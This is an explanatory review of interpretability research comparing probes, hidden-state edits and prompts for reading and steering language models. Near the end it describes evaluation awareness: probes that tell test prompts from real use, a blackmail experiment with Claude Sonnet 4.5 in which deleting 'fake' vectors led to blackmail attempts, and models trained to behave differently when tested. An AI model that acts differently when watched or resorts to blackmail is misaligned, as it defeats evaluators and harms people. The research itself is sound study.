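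In Llama 2 7B, 26 of the 27 concepts tested each had a roughly consistent direction, the exception being the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", adding increasing amounts of the male-to-female steering vector made "queen" the top prediction and pushed "king" out of the top five, without making the capitalised "King" more likely relative to "king". Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the study's proposed inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that concepts are nearly perpendicular practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't be. This objection weakens the evidence for the inner product but not the steering results.

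This theory explains off-target effects better than it explains edits that do nothing. At the last step, pushing along $\bar\gamma_W$ must change the choice between "king" and "queen", because the direction comes from the output words. But pushing along a direction found by a probe trained with labels on a middle layer may not change the output, so researchers have to test whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

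### Erasing a property

One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to delete it and see whether the model's predictions get worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used from the hidden states, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

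In the door example, the procedure would remove the first number, find that the answer can still be read from the second, and remove that too. The model could then no longer write correctly about the door. Amnesic probing can therefore detect that a model uses a property even when the first probe's direction has no effect, but it doesn't identify which of the removed directions affects the output.

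Elazar and colleagues applied it to the last layer of BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
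|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can easily find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but BERT predicts words just as well when that information is removed. Parts of speech clearly matter, since removing information about them harms prediction far more than removing random directions does. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them leaves only 30 directions, and keeping only 30 directions after random removal is nearly as harmful.

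A null result applies only to the layer and task tested. In the table's experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends from the last layer lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing it from layer 6 had the largest effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them by the last.

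A drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because the removed directions may also carry related features, such as a word's position in the sentence. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. The method also removes only information that a linear classifier can find. After they deleted information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

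### Reversing a property

A stronger test changes the hidden state to encode the opposite value and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this with a method called AlterRep in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause "the officers love", so it should be "is" to agree with "skater". A model that treated the blank as part of the clause might predict "are" to agree with "officers".

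They used the procedure from amnesic probing to find eight perpendicular directions $w_k$ (each of length 1 here) that separate words inside such clauses from words outside. With $h_N$ for the rest of the hidden state, the two edits are

$$h^{\text{inside}} = h_N + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{8}|w_k\cdot h|\,w_k, \qquad h^{\text{outside}} = h_N - \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{8}|w_k\cdot h|\,w_k$$

The absolute values ensure that all eight classifiers give the intended answer. The number $\alpha$, set to 4 in the main experiments, makes the change larger than a simple mirror image.

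Probes were accurate in all 12 layers of BERT, but only edits in the middle layers changed the verb as predicted. In layer 7, marking the blank as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points. Marking it as outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, since it started at only 8%. Among sentences that BERT had got wrong before the edit, the drop was as large as 16 points.

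General damage to the hidden state does not explain this pattern well. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both plural, or when there was no relative clause. Edits in ten random eight-dimensional subspaces did not produce the predicted changes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifiers only on past-tense verbs, which mostly look the same in singular and plural, so that the edit would be unlikely to change number directly. The edits still worked, though less strongly, when the researchers learned the directions from a different type of relative clause.

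The failures in other layers are weaker evidence because, as Ravfogel and colleagues warn, later non-linear layers may transform the edited state in ways that a linear method can't capture. An edit that changes the verb shows that the edited directions affect it, but the model may still use the clause even if an edit has no effect.

HDMI, short for "hidden-state driven margin intervention", dispenses with the probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, edit the hidden state along the gradient of the difference between two word scores. To change "is" to "are" after "The key", the gradient at the last layer is simply

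$$\nabla_h\,(z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}) = u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$$

where $u$ is a word's row of the unembedding. Raising only the score of "are" could backfire. If the row for "is" were twice the row for "are", the same push would raise the score of "is" twice as much.

At the last layer, the arithmetic of this edit favours "are", so a changed verb would not show how the model represents number. Khorasani and colleagues instead test the edited state with separate probes. Completeness measures how strongly a probe reads the subject as plural after the edit, and selectivity measures how little the edit changes what a probe reads about something else, such as the number of another noun nearby. On ordinary Wikipedia sentences with Llama 3 8B, HDMI scored 0.94 for completeness and 0.81 for selectivity, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep.

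These scores show that a push towards "are" also makes the hidden state look plural to a probe. They don't show that the model normally uses that plural information to choose "are", and they don't measure the generated text. In one of the paper's own examples of text editing, which uses a variant of HDMI, the edit changed the pronouns but the character remained a boy. After the edit from "his" to "her", the model wrote about a boy who took "her own bag", and began the next sentence with "She".

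### An edit that opens an unused pathway

A probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. The opposite error is also possible, since an edit can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers swap only the component along one direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

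$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third number carries information from the input to the output. The first number, like the one that the door probe reads, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and on 5, then replace the first run's component along the direction halfway between the first two axes with the second run's. The hidden state $(1, 0, 1)$ becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly what the network outputs for 5, even though the swap leaves the third number unchanged. The swap takes information about the other input from the useless first number and moves it into the dormant second number, which affects the output.

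Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a store, and John then hands some milk to somebody. The model correctly names Mary as the recipient, and to do this it tracks which name came first. They trained one direction inside the feed-forward step of layer 8, and another in the hidden state after that layer, so that a swap would make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

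| What the swap replaced | Preference lost (%) | Wrong name chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward step: everything | −8 | 0 |
| Feed-forward step: trained direction | 47 | 4 |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 14 | 0.2 |
| Hidden state: everything | 124 | 55 |
| Hidden state: trained direction | 141 | 75 |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 128 | 63 |

Swapping everything inside the feed-forward step slightly helped the model choose the right name, but swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half the preference. The step holds 3,072 numbers but writes only 768 to the hidden state, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the direction's effect disappeared. The direction in the hidden state passed the same check, and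 they argue that the hidden state is less prone to the illusion. They also show that weight edits like ROME's can work through a dormant pathway, which would explain why such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its axes makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, so the distinction there is artificial. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

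The feed-forward step may instead carry the information in two places whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward step along such a pathway would need a cancelling pair. However an illusion is defined, the contrast between −8% and 47% is a good reason not to conclude that the model normally tracks the order of the names in that step.

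### Readable after 1,000 training steps

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and steering during training in six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The four families of tasks all use controlled contrasts between answer formats. Xun fixed the measures and decision rules before collecting the main data.

At every model size and every point in training, the probes scored at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own answers were much worse at first. On the same scale, the 12-billion-parameter model's answers scored 0.52 at step 1,000 and 0.91 at the end of training.

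To steer a model, Xun added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state at one layer. The effect is the average change in the score of the correct answer relative to its closest rival. Xun compared it with the effects of random directions of the same length:

$$z = \frac{\text{effect of the probe's direction} - \text{average effect of random directions}}{\text{standard deviation for random directions}}$$

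In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, $z$ was between −2 and 2, so steering along the probe's direction was indistinguishable from steering along a random one. Four of the five exceptions were negative, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was 2.49, for the largest model at step 8,000, but that model's score was back within the range by step 16,000. About two of 48 scores would fall outside the range by chance, so the one positive score is weak evidence, but four negative scores so close together are harder to attribute to chance. A replication in two OLMo 2 models gave similar results, with smaller differences.

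The probes were almost never wrong on a model 1,000 steps into training, less than 1% of the way through, even though the model could barely answer the questions. They may have detected a surface cue in the prompt rather than the answer. Xun reports no comparison with random labels or an untrained network, and Hewitt and Liang's probes identified parts of speech with 96% accuracy on an untrained network. If the probes detected a cue that doesn't help the model answer, steering along the direction they found should fail, but that wouldn't mean the model had represented the answer without using it.

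Wang and colleagues did correct for random labels in two Pythia models, and found a different order of events. The training loss's sensitivity to a property's directions first peaked before the property's readability rose most steeply for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. Both findings can be right, because a model can be sensitive to a direction without being consistently steerable along it. Wang and colleagues squared the gradients, so influence in either direction counts, while Xun averaged signed changes, which can cancel across prompts.

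The steering test also makes only one small edit. Xun defends this as the most direct test of whether a reading direction is also a writing direction, and as easy to compare across models. The effects also stayed flat at every strength tested. But the relative size of an edit of length 1 changed during training. In the largest model, the typical size of the hidden state's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so the edit went from about 26 times that size to less than half of it.

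Random edits had almost no effect either. In the largest model, they typically changed the answer score by 0.033, enough to change the odds between two words by about 3%. The probe's direction never changed the score by more than 0.016 in any model. Without a comparison edit known to work at the same layer, such as swapping the whole hidden state, this null result doesn't show whether the model doesn't use the direction or small edits at that layer don't matter. In other studies, edits have often had to be made at several layers to work. In Othello-GPT, after a single edit, the next layer partly restored the original disc.

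*Lagged Coupling* is good evidence that an accurate probe may not supply a working steering vector, but much weaker evidence that these models can't be steered. Xun suggests using larger edits, or choosing directions by their effect on the output.

### Controls for an intervention

The relative-clause experiment has most of the controls that an intervention needs. For a direction that is supposed to represent "the chest is empty", a convincing test would include these:

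1. **A swap of the whole hidden state.** Copy the state at the chosen token and layer from a story in which the key is still in the chest. If the text doesn't change, a failed edit along one direction in the same place says very little. If the direction works where the whole swap doesn't, it may be using a dormant pathway.
2. **Edits both ways, at realistic sizes.** Moving the state towards "empty" should stop the model from taking things out of the chest, and moving it the other way should allow this again. The component along the direction should stay within the range that real stories produce.
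3. **Random directions of the same length, at the same token and layer.** These show how much of the effect any disturbance would cause.
4. **A check for disconnected parts.** Remove whatever later components cannot read from the direction. The effect should survive.
5. **Scores from the generated text.** A probe that now reports an empty chest may only be measuring the edit itself. The text should also keep the door locked and the key in the player's hand.
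6. **New stories.** The direction should work on other containers and other wordings, including stories that never use the word "empty".

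## When an edit controls text better than a prompt

Suppose a prompt says that the chest is empty, but the model still writes that the player takes an apple out of it. An edit to the hidden state for "chest" then stops this. Before concluding that the edit controls the text better than the prompt does, one would have to check four things:

1. The prompt states the information clearly.
2. The model writes text that conflicts with it anyway.
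3. The edit supplies the same information and no more.
4. The edited text is just as fluent, and other facts and abilities are intact.

### GPT-J and the biographies

The occupation test by Hernandez, Li and Andreas meets some of these conditions, because REMEDI built its vector from the same biographical sentence that GPT-J often ignored, and the edit didn't make the text more repetitive.

However, the biographies often imply an occupation without stating it. In one, Jamie "specializes in the training of athletes, most specifically golfers". Without the edit, GPT-J wrote that Jamie was a professional golfer, which is wrong but related to the sentence. After the edit, it wrote that Jamie was a professor of dietetics, although the sentence doesn't mention food. The dietetics may come from the labelled biographies the editor trained on. A fairer comparison would have included some of those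 biographies in the prompt, along with the list of possible occupations.

For famous entities, the prompt includes the new fact, and sometimes this is enough without an edit. When the prompt placed the Kingdom of the Netherlands in Antarctica, GPT-J described a sovereign state in Antarctica.

GPT-J is also a 2021 model. In Llama 2 13B, the edit's advantage almost disappeared on occupations, though not on famous entities. Hernandez, Li and Andreas cite prompt injection, in which text in the input makes a model ignore its earlier instructions, as a possible sign that larger models still have the problem. But prompt injection involves instructions rather than the facts that REMEDI edits. The comparisons on newer models described below also test topics, styles and formats, so they are only indirect evidence about editing entities.

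### Five hundred topics

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with eleven other ways to make a model bring a topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The researchers tested 500 topics at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most methods could learn from 144 example answers per topic, half of which contained the topic. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the topic, and the researchers placed this instruction before an ordinary request.

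A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the topic ($C$), how relevant it was to the request ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes it 0. The table also shows how well each method detects a topic in existing text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

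| Method | Detecting the topic | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few active directions, called features. Researchers then label the features with topics.

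Prompting beat every other method on average. Across hundreds of topics, the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, another case where a direction that works well for reading a model's representation works poorly for editing it. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the request.

LoReFT, a steering-like method that AxBench classes as fine-tuning, learns a more flexible change to hidden states than adding one vector. It came closer to prompting, with an average score of 0.741, and slightly beat it on one of the four sets of topics.

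### Steering towards a topic and editing a fact

AxBench rewards a model for mentioning a topic, regardless of what it writes about that topic. A story in which Euler the mathematician spends an evening at the opera could get full marks for the topic "opera". The same story would be a failure for REMEDI, whose edit was supposed to change Euler's field to opera. A fact edit has to change how the text describes one entity without changing how it describes others, while topic steering usually adds the same vector at every token.

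In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely steering works with increasingly specific goals. The table shows their results for personality traits in Gemma 2 9B, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines the same three kinds of rating. The trained vector comes from RePS, a method that Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*.

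| Goal | Prompt | Difference of averages | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, such as expressing autonomy | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| Narrower, such as expressing it through self-directed choice | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Exact, such as using the word "self-authored" | 3.17 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

Both kinds of vector match or beat the prompt on broad goals, but the difference of averages fails almost completely when the goal is an exact wording, which a prompt can include. Using a particular word and attributing a property to a particular person are different tasks, but both require more precision than a general change of tone.

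Prompts can also include examples, which makes the comparison with trained vectors fairer. Adding three examples raised the average prompting score across all goals from 2.90 to 3.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, but made almost no difference in Gemma.

### Better steering, and what it costs

RePS trains a vector on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the topic and one without. Adding the vector should make the answer with the topic more probable, and removing its direction should do the opposite. On the larger and newer Gemma 3 models, RePS scored 1.230 (12 billion parameters) and 1.269 (27 billion), while prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547.

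The choice of features partly explains the poor result for sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the AxBench score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using tags people gave to forum posts, and came close to the LoRA score. Both methods still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but they also describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage to the model.

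Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, reversed the ranking by making the edit imitate a prompt. They ran models with and without a steering prompt and compared the hidden states. The prompt changed some tokens' hidden states strongly and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods push every token equally. Their edit therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

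$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h_i + b)\; z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to push token $i$. With the smaller Gemma 2 model, A-PSR, the version that works at every layer, scored 0.871 on AxBench, compared with 0.731 for prompting. With the larger model, A-PSR scored 1.120 and prompting scored 1.075. The gains came from including the topic more fully. The smaller model's answers also became noticeably less relevant.

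In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including A-PSR, on the same two models. To look for damage that AxBench would miss, they also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests. Whenever a hidden-state edit included the topic more strongly than prompting did, it also caused more side effects overall. In the larger model, A-PSR raised the topic rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on their normalised measures.

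This largely undoes the reversal on AxBench, though the exact balance depends on how one weighs the different kinds of damage. Steering can still produce more of a topic than a prompt does, but with side effects. The effect on the topic often carried over to requests in other languages, where the side effects tended to be worse.

### When a prompt conflicts with a habit

Prompting works less well when it has to overcome a model's usual behavior. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to solve mathematics problems and give the answer in a box, using a standard formatting command, in one task and as plain text in another. Prompting worked well for boxed answers, but steering worked better than prompting for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models have a habit of boxing answers, which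 the plain-text instruction has to override.

This is similar to GPT-J ignoring the mention of Anita's law office. In both cases, the model writes something other than what the prompt specifies. But the edit here changes a format rather than a fact, and its vector comes from examples of both kinds of answer, so it draws on more information than the instruction does.

In many cases, steering only the last token of the prompt had most of the effect of steering throughout the answer, and it preserved more of the model's accuracy. Steering that one token could even affect the format of an answer that came after a long stretch of reasoning.

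Steering also has an advantage when a user tries to cancel the instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave Gemma 3 models simple rules about what to leave out of an answer, then had the user tell the models to ignore those rules. They scored how well the models kept to the rules while giving fluent, relevant answers, again from 0 to 2. With the rule at the start of the prompt, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.427 and the 27-billion-parameter model 0.275. With a steering vector instead, they scored 0.870 and 0.734. Larger models follow instructions better, including instructions to ignore earlier ones, but a user's message doesn't remove a steering vector.

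Prompting still kept topics out of answers better than steering did when requests merely encouraged those topics. Placing the rule after the user's message worked about as well as steering when the attack consisted of many examples of broken rules.

### Adding prompts and steering together

A prompt adds tokens, and an edit changes the hidden states of existing ones, but later tokens receive both through attention. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, an edit to one existing token can have exactly the same effect on an attention head as an added prompt token. Write $a_j$ for the weight that the head gives to token $j$, before dividing by the total, and $v_j$ for the vector it takes from that token. The edited token $n$ can stand in for itself and the prompt token $p$ if

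$$a_n' = a_n + a_p, \qquad v_n' = \frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

For example, if $a_n = 1$, $v_n = 2$, $a_p = 3$ and $v_p = 6$, the edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value of 5. Both versions then contribute 20 to the head's sum and 4 to its total weight. The theorem's main condition is that the edit can change a token's weight without changing its value. The theorem also covers only one head and holds everything else fixed, and a match becomes harder to maintain as prompts get longer.

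*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader account. In the experiments, a model reads questions about whether it would make certain statements, each followed by the answer a particular persona, such as a narcissist, would give. The model's belief in the persona is the probability it then assigns to that persona's answer to a new question.

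In Bayesian statistics, the log odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its log odds beforehand plus the strength of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples in the prompt as evidence and steering as a change to the starting odds. If $P$ is the belief, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the steering strength, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The number $b$ gives the log odds with no examples and no steering, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly evidence builds up. (Here $\alpha$ is an exponent, not a steering strength.)

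With $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering ($m = 0$), the belief reaches 50% after 36 examples, because $\sqrt{36} = 6$. It reaches 50% after 16 examples with $m = 1$, and after 4 with $m = 2$. At 16 examples, raising $m$ from 0 to 2 takes the belief from 12% to 88%, so a modest edit can cause a sudden change in behaviour when the prompt has already brought the model close to the threshold.

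They fitted these four numbers to the average behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on five personas, with up to 128 examples. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples the model would need to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97.

This is good evidence that the two effects add together within the range tested. It is weaker evidence that the model performs anything like Bayesian inference, because a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit many S-shaped curves. The relationship broke down at large steering strengths. Steering usually worked only at one layer or a few, and in some models it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues tested personas and a sentiment task with scrambled labels, not facts about entities.

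If the account is right, an edit reduces the number of examples needed, but a long enough prompt could have the same effect, because enough evidence eventually outweighs any starting odds. The account is also a reason to combine edits with prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for formatting instructions, using the single-layer version of their edit. Four models followed 7 to 24 percentage points more of the instructions with the prompt and edit together than with the prompt alone, but coherence fell by up to 6 points out of 100.

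### A model's belief about being tested

Some prompts supply almost no evidence, however often they repeat a claim. Suppose a model treats its situation as a test, and the prompt says that everything is real. Somebody designing a test could write the same sentence, so it is about as likely in a test as in real use:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{sentence}\mid\text{real use})}{P(\text{sentence}\mid\text{test})} \approx 0$$

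Steering doesn't depend on a prompt being convincing, so editing a model's representation of its own situation could plausibly work where a prompt doesn't.

There is some evidence that models represent the difference between tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes can separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B and correctly classify current safety tests as tests. The probes could be detecting the artificial style of test prompts, so this alone doesn't show that the model acts on the distinction.

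In the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, deleting lens vectors such as "fake" led to some blackmail attempts. But the experiment compared the edited model with an unedited one and didn't test a prompt insisting that the scenario was real, so it can't establish that an edit was necessary.

A stronger test would use a model whose behaviour in real use is known, for instance because researchers trained it to behave differently in tests. They could then check whether steering makes the model behave in tests as it does in real use when a prompt doesn't, and whether random edits of the same size do too. If the model's behaviour in real use isn't known, more bad behaviour after an edit could mean either that the model now acts as it would in real use or that the edit has damaged its judgement.

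### Access, cost and inspection

Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it, but editing its hidden states requires control over its computation. That usually means running an open model or working for the company that operates a closed one.

Adding an existing steering vector takes very little computation, whereas a prompt takes up space in the input. Finding the vector takes more computation. In AxBench, each example answer cost less than $0.00006 to generate, but choosing the training settings took much more work. For RePS and each competing method, Wu, Yu and colleagues ran 72 trials to find good settings for the Gemma 2 models and 168 for Gemma 3.

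Someone who wants slightly more of a topic has to reword the prompt and see what happens. A vector's strength can take any value, but a strength that works for one topic, layer or method can be too weak or harmful for another. AxBench tried 14 strengths for each topic. Zhu and Zhu tried only four for simple vector addition, and in one experiment they chose the strongest effect that kept at least 80% of the model's original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

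A prompt is also easier to check, because anyone who has the full input can read it. A vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and its label may be wrong. REMEDI's vectors come from a written description, but the Jamie example suggests that the edit can add things the description doesn't contain. A transcript of the conversation also wouldn't show that anyone had used an edit.
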